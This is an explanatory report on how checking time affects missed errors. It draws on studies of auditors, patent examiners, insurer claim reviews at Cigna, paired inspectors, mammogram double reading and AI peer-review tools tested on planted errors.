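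These accounts make it plausible that overwork leads to missed errors, but they don't establish a threshold of 60 hours. Nobody gave the auditors financial statements with planted errors and counted how many they found after 50, 60 or 70 hours of work. Auditors don't know how many errors they miss, so they can't tell from experience when their miss rate starts to rise. If it rose gradually from 40 hours onwards, people asked for a threshold might still name a round number such as 60. Also, 29% of respondents thought the number of hours made no difference to quality.

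The sample was also narrow. Persellin and colleagues emailed accounting graduates of three universities, and 22% completed the survey. Most of the auditors who responded lived in Texas and worked, or had worked, for one of the four largest firms. About 80% were below the rank of manager. More than 60% had left auditing, although current and former auditors gave similar answers. People who resented their hours may have been more likely to reply.

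Weekly hours indicate how tired auditors may be but not how fast they are checking, so even an accurate threshold in hours per week would not be an inspection rate. An auditor who divides 65 hours equally among three clients spends about 22 hours on each, while one who divides 50 hours equally between two spends 25. If both had two clients, the auditor working 65 hours would have more time for each.

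### Companies that moved their year-end

The best evidence that busy seasons do little harm comes from companies that changed their year-end. Pacheco Paredes and Wheatley (2019), in *The effect of changing fiscal year-ends on audit fees and audit quality*, studied moves into and out of auditors' busy periods. When companies moved to a quieter period, their fees fell and their auditors needed less effort, but audit quality did not change. Comparing the same company before and after the move removes lasting differences, such as industry, between companies with December year-ends and others.

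The result does not prove that workload is harmless. Companies choose when to move, and may do so after a merger or change of strategy that also affects their accounts. The indirect measures of quality also vary so much from year to year that a small improvement would be hard to detect.

The fall in effort suggests another explanation. Busy auditors may need more hours to do equally good work. If so, they can maintain quality by working longer, as tired checkers can when they set their own pace. The busy season would then lead to higher fees and longer working weeks instead of more missed errors.

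Other results are mixed. Westfall, Harris and Williams (2018), in *Workload Leverage and the Effect on Audit Quality*, examined the workloads of US audit offices from 2004 to 2015. At the four largest audit firms, heavier workloads were associated with lower audit quality only for clients that were not "accelerated filers", which are mostly larger companies with earlier reporting deadlines. At smaller firms, heavier workloads were associated with lower quality for accelerated filers. The researchers suggest that fatigue sets in at different times in different firms, but dividing a sample into several groups is likely to produce some differences by chance.

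Whitehouse (2016) reports research from the University of Alabama and Louisiana State University that linked heavy auditor workloads to larger abnormal accruals and more restatements. Busier auditors also gave fewer warnings that a company might fail, even when it showed signs of distress.

The studies suggest that the busy season is more likely to have a modest effect on borderline accounting choices than to cause a large rise in missed material errors. They don't rule out a large rise, because material errors rarely come to light. None of the studies measured a miss rate, so they provide no way to calculate a half-detection throughput for auditors.

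### The workload disclosure rule

The PCAOB tried to make auditors' workloads public with *Firm and Engagement Metrics* (2024). The rule, adopted on 21 November 2024, would have required firms to publish figures about themselves and about their audits of larger listed companies. According to the accounting news site Going Concern, these figures included the average weekly hours worked by partners and managers, including time on other clients, training and administration. Firms would also have had to report staff experience and the share of audit hours worked before and after the year-end.

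Audit firms objected that outsiders could misunderstand the figures. PwC told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which must approve the PCAOB's rules, that investors might draw the wrong conclusions from incomplete information and that the PCAOB had underestimated the cost. The American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body, said the rule would especially burden small and midsized firms, as Bramwell reported in *AIPCA to SEC* (2024). The Center for Audit Quality (2025) criticised the PCAOB's economic analysis and its process.

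Supporters included consumer groups and the Council of Institutional Investors, whose members can lose money when auditors miss a misstatement. Robert Conway, a former KPMG partner who had also worked at the PCAOB, argued that heavy workloads had persisted throughout his 45 years in and around the profession because quality conflicts with profit. He thought the directors on a company's audit committee, who oversee its auditor, could use the figures to ask whether the audit team had enough time.

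The firms' concern about misinterpretation was reasonable, since a high workload figure could mean either that a team was overstretched or that it was investigating a problem thoroughly. The figure also left out staff below manager, who do much of the detailed checking. Still, publication would have let researchers compare actual hours across many firms, instead of relying on fees or one firm's private records.

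The rule never took effect. The PCAOB withdrew it on 11 February 2025, before the SEC had voted on it (SEC, *Notice of Withdrawal of Proposed Rules on Firm Reporting*, 2025). The board had consulted the SEC and said it would work on a version that the SEC's new leaders could approve (Ho, *In a Win for Audit Firms, PCAOB Withdraws Transparency Rules*, 2025). In May 2026 the PCAOB's own new leaders dropped almost all the pending projects they had inherited (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects*, 2026).

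A month later the board asked the public whether it should take up the subject again, as Ho reported in *PCAOB seeks public input on standard-setting priorities for the first time* (2026). The PCAOB's agenda as of late November 2026, *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, lists the metrics only as a research project. Staff plan to ask audit firms which figures they already monitor, and to ask investors and audit committees which, "if any", they would find useful.

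## Patent examiners and the economics of checking speed

The US Patent and Trademark Office gives examiners fewer hours per application each time it promotes them, so researchers can study the same people as their time per task shrinks. None of the audit studies did this. Examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent, a legal right to stop others from making or selling it for a limited period. The invention has to be new and more than an obvious step from what people already knew.

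In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2014), law professors Frakes and Wasserman compared examiners' decisions before and after these promotions. They published the final version in 2017.

### Fewer hours after each promotion

The office receives 300,000 to 500,000 applications a year, and an examiner spends an average of 19 hours on each. In that time the examiner reads the application, searches earlier patents and publications (prior art), writes to the applicant and often interviews the applicant's lawyer. The law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who cannot state a reason for rejecting it has to grant it. Running out of time therefore leads to misses, meaning patents on inventions that don't qualify.

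The hours depend on the technical field and on the examiner's pay grade, which runs from GS-7 to GS-14 for most examiners. Each promotion cuts the hours by 10% to 15%. The table shows the hours in a simple field and a complex one, and how much the share of applications granted rose from its level at GS-7.

| Pay grade | Hours, compound tools | Hours, artificial intelligence | Rise in grant rate, percentage points | Rise after separating out years of experience |
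|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | 13.5 | 5.0 |
| GS-13, partial signing authority | 11.0 | 25.3 | 16.1 | 7.7 |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | 19.0 | 10.8 |

The data cover about 9,000 examiners and 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 onwards and decided by July 2012. The office granted 68% of the applications. Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner's work at different grades, which removes lasting differences between lenient and strict examiners. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a group of 8 to 15 examiners in the same field, so a promotion should not bring better applications.

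Halving examiners' review time raised the grant rate by 9 to 19 percentage points, depending on the method used. If every examiner had as many hours as a GS-7 examiner, the patent office would issue an estimated 60,000 to 80,000 fewer patents a year.

Examiners also searched less. In the patents they granted, the share of prior-art references that came from the examiner instead of the applicant fell by 4 points between GS-7 and GS-14, compared with an overall average of 55%. Obviousness fell as a share of the grounds for rejection by 4.4 points, compared with an average of 45%. Obviousness rejections are the slowest to write because the examiner has to piece together several sources and argue that a skilled person would have combined them, whereas one earlier source that covers the whole invention is enough to show that it isn't new.

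These changes are small compared with the rise in grants, but the measures are crude. A list of references leaves out any search that found nothing, and the data record only whether an examiner made an obviousness rejection, not how strong it was.

### Were the extra patents weaker?

Frakes and Wasserman looked at renewals for signs that the additional patents were poor, since more grants would be an improvement if junior examiners had been rejecting sound applications. They assume that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly. Owners must pay fees to keep a patent in force and tend to let worthless ones lapse. Patents that examiners granted at GS-14 were 22 percentage points less likely to be renewed after four years than those they granted at GS-7, and 42 points less likely after eight years.

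The eight-year drop is too large to come from the extra patents alone. Frakes and Wasserman's estimates imply that the grant rate rose from about 54% to 73%, so about a quarter of the patents granted at GS-14 were extra ones. Even if owners had renewed none of those and treated the rest as before, the renewal rate would have fallen by only about a quarter. It fell by 24% at four years, which the extra patents could just explain, but by 47% at eight.

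Citations from later patents, another common measure of value, rose over the early promotions and fell over the later ones, ending close to where they began. GS-7 examiners received slightly more applications from small organisations, and those applications may have been less valuable on average, which could explain the early rise. Neither measure tests validity directly. Owners renew patents that make money, so a drug company will keep renewing an invalid patent that protects a best-seller, and the owner of a valid patent on a product that nobody buys will let it lapse.

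### What else a promotion changes

Promoted examiners earn more, have more experience and may face less supervision. The last two promotions in the table let them sign some or all decisions without a senior colleague's approval. An unsupervised examiner might take less care, but the grant rate also rose at the earlier promotions, which brought no formal change in supervision.

Supervisors may still have informally relaxed their oversight. Frakes and Wasserman respond that obviousness rejections, which take the most time, fell the most, while rejections for unsuitable subject matter or lack of usefulness did not fall. An examiner who had simply become careless would have no particular reason to keep making those rejections as often as before.

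The pattern within each grade also supports this conclusion. The grant rate jumped on promotion and then declined as examiners stayed in the grade. By their ninth year at GS-14, it was about 7 percentage points lower than when they arrived. Higher pay cannot easily explain this, because examiners continue to get raises within a grade. Supervision could explain it only if supervisors relaxed their scrutiny at each promotion and then gradually tightened it again.

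But the allotted hours stay short throughout the grade, so the decline also means that examiners learn to do more in the time they have. The jump after a promotion therefore overstates the lasting harm from shorter hours. The office has a reasonable case for giving experienced examiners less time, and the dispute is over how much less.

Nobody knows how many of the applications were invalid, so the study gives no miss rate. For a rough estimate, suppose every rejection was correct, counting abandoned applications as rejections. GS-7 examiners rejected 46% of applications. If GS-14 examiners rejected 27%, the random-search curve implies that the junior examiners caught about half of the invalid applications and the senior ones about 30% in half the time. If the grant rate rose by only 11 points from GS-7 to GS-14, the figures are about 90% and 70%. Senior examiners could therefore be working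 above or below the throughput at which they would catch half of the invalid applications.

### Drug patents and two extra hours

Frakes and Wasserman (2020) returned to the question in *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, using data on drug patents and the exact dates of examiners' promotions. A drug company first patents the active ingredient and usually adds secondary patents later, on features such as the dose or whether the drug is a capsule or a gel. These secondary patents can delay cheaper generic versions, because a generic manufacturer has to either challenge the listed patents or wait for them to expire.

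After an examiner's promotion, the likelihood that their secondary patents were valid, judged by indirect markers, dropped by 10 percentage points, then returned to its earlier level within a year. Active-ingredient patents showed no such drop. Examiners can search for a chemical structure quickly, so a shorter time allowance should matter less for these patents.

The office had left most time allowances unchanged since 1976, but in February 2010 it gave every examiner two more hours per application without promoting anyone. The marker of validity for drug patents then rose. Pay and supervision cannot explain the rise, although other changes at the office around that time could have contributed.

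Frakes and Wasserman estimate that giving examiners 50% more time would lower the share of invalid secondary patents by 10 percentage points. In their simulation, one year of examination with the extra time would bring generic drugs to market earlier by a combined 18.5 years, or about a year each for nearly 19 products. Litigation savings and the overall economic gain from lower prices would each be at least roughly double the cost of the extra time. These figures depend on several other estimates, including how quickly generics arrive and how far they reduce prices.

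The legal scholar Mark Lemley argued in 2001 that extra examination was a poor investment. Few patents ever lead to a lawsuit or a licence, so he thought it cheaper to let the courts examine those few closely. His argument is strongest for ordinary patents that nobody cares about and weakest for drug patents, since a single bad one can keep prices high for years. Lemley and those who favour more examination can both be right if the office gives more time to applications where wrongly granting a patent would be expensive.

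### The speed that costs least

The best-time calculation for self-paced checkers is a simple version of the optimum-speed models that Morawski, Drury and Karwan (1992) developed. It can also show what happens when the person who sets the speed bears only part of the cost of a miss. Let w be the wage per minute, q the prevalence, c the full cost of a missed defect and f the share of that cost that falls on whoever sets the speed. With the exponential curve for random search, that person's cost per item is

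wt + fcq × exp(−t/τ)

The best time follows in three steps:

1. As before, checking should stop when more time saves only as much as it costs, which is when (fcq ÷ τ) × exp(−t/τ) = w.
2. The miss rate, exp(−t/τ), is then wτ ÷ (fcq), and solving for the time gives t = τ × ln(fcq ÷ wτ).
3. Multiplying the miss rate by the prevalence gives the escape rate, wτ ÷ (fc).

In this example, the search time constant is 60 seconds, the wage is $1 a minute, each miss costs $500 and the prevalence is 5%. The last column is the sum of the wages and the full cost of the misses, whoever pays it.

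| Share of the cost borne | Time per item | Defects found | Escape rate | Total cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 193 seconds | 96% | 0.2% | $4.22 |
| A tenth | 55 seconds | 60% | 2% | $10.92 |
| A twentieth | 13 seconds | 20% | 4% | $20.22 |
| 4% or less | 0 | 0% | 5% | $25.00 |

An employer who bears a tenth of the cost of missed defects has no financial reason to slow down. Going from 55 seconds per item to 193 would cost the employer a net $1.40 more per item, even with fewer misses, while saving everyone else $8.10. In this example, an employer who bears 8% of the cost chooses a speed of about 87 items an hour, at which the checker catches half the defects. If the share is any smaller, the most profitable speed is one at which the checker misses most of them.

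The formula for the escape rate does not include prevalence. If the factory halves its defects to 2.5% and the employer bears the full cost, the best checking time falls from 193 seconds to 152, and 0.2% of items still escape with a defect. Better production continues to shorten checks without changing the escape rate until prevalence falls to 0.2%, when checking is no longer worth its cost.

A higher cost of a miss justifies only moderately more checking time. If a miss costs ten times as much, the checker should spend another 2.3τ on each item, here 138 seconds, which cuts the escape rate to a tenth. For patents, this would mean a substantial but limited increase in hours for applications that could block a major drug.

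The model leaves out false alarms and assumes that extra time can eventually reveal every defect. If the checker can never find more than 80% of defects, the best time with the full cost is slightly shorter, at 180 seconds, and detection is 76%. To do better, an employer would have to spend the money on something other than time.

### Making the employer pay for misses

The Patent Office probably bears very little of the cost of the invalid patents it grants. Competitors, courts and consumers pay for them. Frakes and Wasserman argued in earlier work that the office's fees even give it a reason to grant more patents when it is short of money.

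Legal liability makes the employer compensate the people it harms. Suppose an employer already bears $50 of the $500 loss from each miss, and one victim in 20 sues successfully. Courts would have to award each successful victim $9,000 for the employer to bear the remaining $450 on average. Ordinary compensation would leave most of that $450 uncovered, because many victims don't know that a check failed, can't prove it or have lost too little to justify a lawsuit. Liability also fails if the employer can't afford to pay.

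Regulators can set penalties high enough to make up for the cases they never discover. But if they punish only discovered misses, an employer may save more by not looking for its own mistakes than by preventing them. In the hospital studies, staff reported few errors even without the threat of a fine.

Reputation helps when customers can see the quality of the check and can go elsewhere. Someone who buys a badly scratched phone knows that the inspection failed. A patient who takes an unsuitable dose may never find out, and an employee who dislikes the company's health insurer often can't choose another.

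Audits reveal misses directly, so the regulator would not need to time anyone. If an auditor accurately re-checked 1,000 items in the example above, they would find about 2 missed defects if the employer had chosen 193 seconds per item and about 20 if it had chosen 55. If auditors re-check 1% of items and charge the employer for each missed defect they find, the charge must be $45,000 to add $450 to the expected cost of a miss. Audits fail when the auditors are also hurried, when the employer can influence them, or when checkers can tell which items will be audited.

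Another drawback of punishing only misses is that a checker can avoid them by rejecting more items. A patent office that had to pay for every invalid patent it granted, but not for inventions it wrongly rejected, could become too strict without examining applications more carefully.

### An insurer's 1.2 seconds per claim

ProPublica reported in March 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The figures came from internal documents that ProPublica reviewed with The Capitol Forum. Software compared the test or treatment with the patient's diagnosis and flagged combinations that Cigna did not consider medically necessary. In many states, an insurer's doctor has to review a claim before the company can deny it on medical grounds. Former employees said the doctors signed the denials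 in batches without opening patients' files, and one said it took ten seconds to do 50.

Denying 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours. At five minutes each, it would take 25,000 hours, the full-time work of more than 70 doctors over the two months. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in that time, which would take about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds each.

Cigna replied that the process, called PxDx (for "procedure to diagnosis"), was simple code-matching for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It said that 94% of these claims were paid automatically, that doctors reviewed the ones whose codes didn't match, and that the denials made up less than 1% of all its claims. A patient's doctor could resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code or appeal. Cigna (2023) also said that nobody went without care because of the review, since it took place after treatment, and that most patients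 would pay nothing extra, since providers in its network should not bill them for a denied service. Becker's reported in *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* that the company sent claims to a doctor for individual review in batches of no more than 50. The former doctor's account matches the batch size but not the description of the review as individual.

In the cost model, each flagged claim is an item, each wrong flag is a defect, and a miss is a denial the doctor signs that the patient didn't deserve. Suppose the doctor's time costs $3 a minute, finding a reason to pay takes two minutes on average, and a wrong denial costs the patient $350, the price of the vitamin D test in one of ProPublica's cases. If a tenth of the flags are wrong and the insurer bears the full cost, the doctor should spend three and a half minutes on each claim and would find 83% of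 the errors. If fewer than 1.7% are wrong, even an insurer that bore the full cost would do best to skip the review.

Cigna's defence is strongest if wrong flags are that rare. No published figure shows whether they are, and the 94% does not help because it counts claims that the software never flagged. Appeals are also a poor guide, since Cigna estimated in one document, according to ProPublica, that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

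Those appeals also affect the insurer's incentive. If everyone who appealed won, wrongly denying a $350 test would cost an average of $17.50 plus the expense of handling appeals, while catching the mistake at the start would cost the full $350. Whoever funds the plan therefore saves money when the doctor misses an error. Cigna says that these savings go to its clients, such as employers, and that its doctors have no incentive to deny claims. Even if that is true, Cigna itself would gain little from a slower review. Under the model, a company in this position would spend only as long on each review as the law requires.

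More time alone might not have helped, because a doctor who sees only the mismatched codes cannot discover why the patient needed the test. The man who had the vitamin D test appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer later found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. The second doctor's mistake was apparently one of judgement or policy.

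Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, reported that Cigna tracked the minutes its doctors spent on coverage decisions. Debby Day, who had worked there for nearly 15 years, said her bosses warned her in 2020 to work faster or risk losing her job. She had been finding errors in the files nurses prepared, including one that listed a newborn's mother as the patient. A doctor under such a threat has more to lose from each extra minute than the company does, so she spends even less time checking.

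Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, but the case has so far established little about speed. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), Judge Dale Drozd repeats the 1.2-second figure only as an allegation. When ruling on a motion to dismiss, a judge generally accepts the plaintiffs' factual claims as true and decides whether they would amount to a legal violation.

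Drozd dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified the terms of their insurance plans that entitled them to payment. He also found that Cigna had not used PxDx to review the insurance claims of three of the six plaintiffs, including the one the case is named after. But he let other plaintiffs continue with a claim that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members. Under the plans, a medical director was to decide what was medically necessary. Drozd held that the plans' plain wording conflicted with Cigna's reading, which would have let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

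In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an algorithm but admitted using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary. It issued a general denial of the paragraph containing the 1.2-second figure.

Another plaintiff left the case in August 2026, and two remained, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). By then, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed that the plaintiffs file their arguments for representing a wider class of patients by 29 October 2026, and the existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027. The documents may show how long the doctors took, but to find out how many errors they missed, independent doctors would have to re-examine a random sample of the denied claims using the patients' files.

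## Two checkers instead of one slower checker

For the same wages, an employer with two checkers can have both examine every item, or give each checker half the items and twice as long for each one. Employers often choose the double check where mistakes are dangerous. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, gives the examples of two radiologists who read the same mammogram and two nurses who calculate the same dose.

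Suppose two checkers each miss 30% of the defects. If their misses are independent, the second checker also misses 30% of the defects that the first one missed, so 9% escape both. If the two tend to miss the same defects, more escape. With m as each checker's miss rate and r as the correlation between their misses,

share that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

If the correlation between the two checkers' misses is 0.5, the pair misses 19.5% of defects. If it is 1, both checkers miss the same defects, so the second check catches nothing more.

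Even the 9% is no better than one checker could achieve with twice the time, because under random search doubling the time squares the miss rate. Adding a second person is better than giving the first more time only if the second notices things the first would keep missing.

Suppose a checker doesn't recognise 20% of the defects and searches for the rest at random. This checker misses 30% of all defects at the normal pace and 21% with twice the time. Adding a colleague who fails to recognise the same defects also lowers the misses to 21%. If the colleague's blind spots are unrelated to the first checker's, the pair misses 9%.

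If two checkers tend to miss the same defects, that is not by itself a reason to use one slower checker instead. If each misses 10% of the easy defects and 50% of the hard ones, and there are equal numbers of each, the pair misses 13% of all defects, rather than the 9% expected if their misses were uncorrelated. But one checker with twice the time would also miss 13%, because the hard defects take longer to find.

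### Missing the same target twice

To find out how many misses are due to chance, researchers can show the same person the same image twice. In *Errors in visual search*, Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024) asked people to look for a T among 17 or 35 Ls. Each display appeared twice, mixed in with hundreds of others. If misses are pure chance, the share of targets missed both times should equal the two miss rates multiplied together. If a person always misses certain targets, the share will be higher.

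Li and colleagues estimate the share of targets that a person would miss every time as

(share missed both times − first miss rate × second miss rate) ÷ (1 − first miss rate − second miss rate + share missed both times)

Someone who misses 30% of the targets on each of two looks, and 19.5% on both, would miss the same 18% or so every time. They would miss 15% of the others by chance on each look. Repeated looks would bring this person's miss rate down towards 18%, but no lower.

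Almost all the misses were due to chance when the letters were white on plain grey. But when the letters varied in contrast and the background resembled the texture of a mammogram, people missed many of the faint targets both times. A dot that jumped around the display did not help, nor did a square that moved over it in a spiral. Drawing a box around every letter reduced the misses, mainly the repeated ones, but people took longer.

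Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe (2026), in *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, showed people each display twice, with two target letters in it. When both letters were clear, people missed a target on both showings in 4.8% of displays, about the rate expected by chance. When one letter was faint, the figure rose to 17.8%. People usually missed the same target again, so the repeated misses were due to the faint letter rather than the display as a whole.

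These experiments compare people with themselves, so they don't show whether a second person would have seen the faint letters. A second person would probably also find faint letters hard to see, but may not share the first person's habit of neglecting one corner.

Evidence from real inspection suggests that inspectors differ somewhat in which defects they miss. See concluded from earlier research that no defect is found by every inspector, and that the same inspector's results change over time. The chip inspectors at IBM also agreed with one another somewhat less often than with their own earlier verdicts.

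### Two inspectors and larger teams

*The Two-Inspector Problem* (1986), by Drury, Karwan and Vanderwarker, uses a mathematical model to compare ways of combining two factory inspectors. Defects are rarer in the second inspection, which tends to raise the miss rate. If a batch of 1,000 items has 20 defects, a first inspector who catches 14 of them and wrongly rejects 49 sound items passes on 937 items with 6 defects, so prevalence falls from 2% to 0.6%.

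The results also depend on what happens when the inspectors disagree. Suppose each misses 30% of defective items and wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones, and their errors are independent. If one rejection is enough, the pair misses 9% of defective items and wrongly rejects nearly 10% of sound ones. If both must reject an item, the pair misses 51% of defective items and wrongly rejects 0.25% of sound ones.

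Part of the benefit of the "one is enough" rule comes from rejecting more items. Under the simplest version of signal detection theory, a single inspector who lowered their threshold for rejection until they rejected as many sound items as the pair would miss 19% of the defects. The second inspector's judgement accounts only for the further drop in missed defects from 19% to 9%.

In the 1986 model, two inspectors did better than one, but the method of combining them changed performance by only 5% to 10%. The effect was probably this small because the model set the best possible rewards and penalties for each inspector, so that their criteria suited the method, and real inspectors may not adjust their criteria so well.

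A second inspector costs less if they examine only the doubtful items. To test this on parts for nuclear weapons, See had inspectors rate their confidence in each verdict. Each inspector also examined 40 parts that an earlier inspector had judged with low or medium confidence. Early results suggested this second review might help, but See concluded from the final analysis that it was neither effective nor efficient.

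One likely reason is that inspectors can be confident about a part because they never saw its defect. Suppose an inspector misses the defects in 30 of 100 defective parts and has doubts about only 10 of those 30. A second inspector who checks only the doubtful parts and catches 70% of their defects finds 7 more, and 23 still escape. The doubtful parts may also be hard for everyone, which would reduce the gain further.

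In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) varied the number of reviewers during the development of a real product at Lucent Technologies. Over 18 months, they randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers to each of 88 pieces of code, which averaged about 300 lines. Some pieces went to two separate teams.

Two reviewers found more defects than one, but teams of four found no more defects than teams of two. Splitting the reviewers into two teams did not help either. The third and fourth reviewers used more staff time without a measurable benefit.

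Reviewers who prepared alone rarely found the same defects. This could happen just because each found very little, so it doesn't necessarily mean they had different blind spots. If two independent reviewers each found 10% of the defects, together they would find 19%, and only one in 19 of the defects found would be on both lists. Four such reviewers should find 34%, so the small overlap makes it harder to explain why larger teams did no better.

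Porter and colleagues found no sign that individuals in the larger teams prepared less well. But those teams dismissed more of the reported problems at their meetings, possibly including some real defects. The experiment may also have missed a benefit of larger teams by chance, since only 13 pieces of code had four reviewers. It did not vary reading speed, so it doesn't show whether one reviewer with twice the time would have done as well as two.

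### Relaxing because someone else checks

The multiplication also assumes that people work as hard in a pair as alone. Psychologists call putting less effort into a shared task "social loafing." In earlier experiments that Cymek describes, people clapped more quietly and pulled less hard on a rope when others were clapping or pulling with them.

Loafing does not always waste money. Under random search, if the second checker spends half the usual time on each item, the pair misses 16% instead of 9%, but the employer pays for fewer hours. One checker taking one and a half times the usual time would also miss 16%. The employer loses more if the second checker takes the full time but is less attentive.

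Cymek tested pairs with simulated mammograms. People looked for the letter E in visual noise, with the letter F as a harmless lookalike. Of the 320 images, 10% contained a target. The display changed colour when people took too long, but they could continue searching. In the first experiment, members of a pair did not see each other's results.

| | One person | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| Searching time per image | 8.0 seconds | 15.3 seconds |
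| Area examined | 89% | 98% |
| Targets found | 40% | 71% |
| False alarms in 320 images | 1.6 | 3.0 |

Two independent people who each found 40% of the targets would together find 64%, so these pairs did slightly better than expected. Members of pairs also found somewhat more targets individually than people working alone, though the difference could be chance. The averages imply a correlation of only about 0.07 between the two members' misses. But nobody in the experiment searched alone for 15 seconds per image, so the extra time could explain the whole improvement.

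In a second experiment, the second person saw marks that supposedly came from the first. The marks were correct for three-quarters of the session and then stopped, leaving nine targets unmarked. Second checkers searched each image for 7.0 seconds, first checkers for 8.9, and people working alone for 7.6. The difference between first and second checkers was statistically significant, but the difference between second checkers and people working alone was not. First checkers may have taken extra care because they expected a partner to see their work.

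Second checkers found 34% of the unmarked targets, similar to the 36% for people working alone. Cymek reviewed other experiments that did find loafing. In one, people spent less time checking a document and missed more errors when they followed a highly reliable colleague, but not when they followed a less reliable one. In another, second checkers sharply reduced their checking when they had other tasks to do at the same time.

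Loafing can be hard to detect from the time people spend. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half of them worked alone, and the others received boards that a robot had supposedly inspected first. The robot's marks covered 91 of the 96 defects, and the five it missed were all in the last quarter of the session.

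Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, while those working after the robot found 3.3. Yet the two groups spent about the same time searching and examined about the same area. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people working after the robot paid less attention to the boards. If so, requiring a minimum viewing time would not have solved the problem. Each person had only five defects to find, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

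Even with this loss, the double check was valuable. The robot missed about 5% of the defects and the students missed a third of those, so the combination missed less than 2%. Students working alone missed about 20%.

Double checks of medicines may suffer from loafing too. In interview studies cited by Cymek, health workers described a reduced sense of responsibility, checks neglected under time pressure and deference to senior colleagues. A nurse who hears a colleague's answer before calculating the dose could easily repeat the colleague's mistake. They would avoid that problem if they calculated the dose separately and then compared answers, but interviews cannot show how many more errors this would catch.

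### Double reading of mammograms

Breast screening shows why the benefit of a second checker is hard to measure. Suppose 10,000 women have mammograms, 40 of them have cancer, and each reader misses 30% of the cancers. One reader finds 28. A second, independent reader finds about 8 more, but this requires 10,000 more readings. If the readers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second reader adds only about 4. A small study could easily fail to detect such a difference.

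Double reading slightly increased cancer detection in some of the studies that Cymek reviews but not in others. In one study, a high rate of false alarms outweighed the gain. In another, second readers who did not know the first reader's result found marginally more cancers than those who did, but they also raised slightly more false alarms.

A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women used AI to decide whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports that radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% in the other group, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference was not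 statistically significant.

Interim results had shown a 44% reduction in the radiologists' reading workload. If workload means the number of readings, radiologists did about 112 readings in place of every 200, so only about one woman in eight had a second human reader.

The nuclear weapons experiment also gave only selected items a second check, but it relied on the first inspector's own doubts to select them. In the Swedish trial, an AI system made the selection without depending on a radiologist to notice anything, so it could send a mammogram to two radiologists even if one of them would have passed it with complete confidence. The trial does not show that one radiologist alone is as good as two, because the AI also assessed the images.

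### AI systems as additional reviewers

AI can also provide extra checks of documents at little cost. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven AI systems, including different versions and settings of the same models. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and all eleven together found 93. Human journal reviewers found about 30% of the major errors in the *BMJ* trial, which used different papers and errors.

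Running the same model three times found no additional errors, but adding different systems did. Litvak notes that other settings might have made repeated runs more varied. Refine.ink, a commercial service, found only 57 errors, but it found the most errors that every other system missed. It cost about $50 per paper, compared with 30 cents for the best model.

The systems still tended to miss the same errors. All eleven missed the same seven of the 100. If their misses had been independent, the chance of all eleven missing a particular error would have been less than one in 5,000. The seven errors were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported every measure they used. Litvak ran the tests between March and June 2026, and newer models may find some of these errors.

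Pooling also produces more comments to read. The eleven systems made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, including duplicates, or about 364 per paper. At one minute per comment, an author would need about six hours to read the comments on one paper. Litvak did not measure how many were false alarms.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning and tested twelve systems on them. Most of the systems had false alarm rates below 10%. Their own system, Skepthical, retrieves the papers an author cites and compares them with the author's claims. In astrophysics it found 47% of the citation errors, while no other system found more than 27%.

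Skepthical had no such advantage in machine learning, where Zubeldia and colleagues think the models were already better trained on the literature. Access to the source helps most when the checker lacks the necessary information, and a second checker with the same gap would add little.

### When a second checker beats more time

Two of the factory studies show how the best choice depends on the job. The table's figures for two checkers are calculated from the studies' measured or fitted detection rates for one checker, assuming that an item is rejected if either checker rejects it. The chip inspectors work at their normal pace, and the steel-bar inspectors spend two minutes on each bar.

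| Defects found | Chips | Steel bars |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 77% | 37% |
| One checker with twice the time | 82% | 84% |
| Two checkers, independent misses | 95% | 60% |
| Two checkers, correlation of 0.5 | 86% | 49% |

Extra time helped the original chip inspectors very little, so adding a second inspector is better than doubling the first one's time unless the correlation between their misses is above about 0.7. For the steel bars, one inspector with twice the time is better, because each inspector has to spend time handling the bar. Two inspectors have only 1.34 minutes of searching between them, compared with 2.67 for the single inspector.

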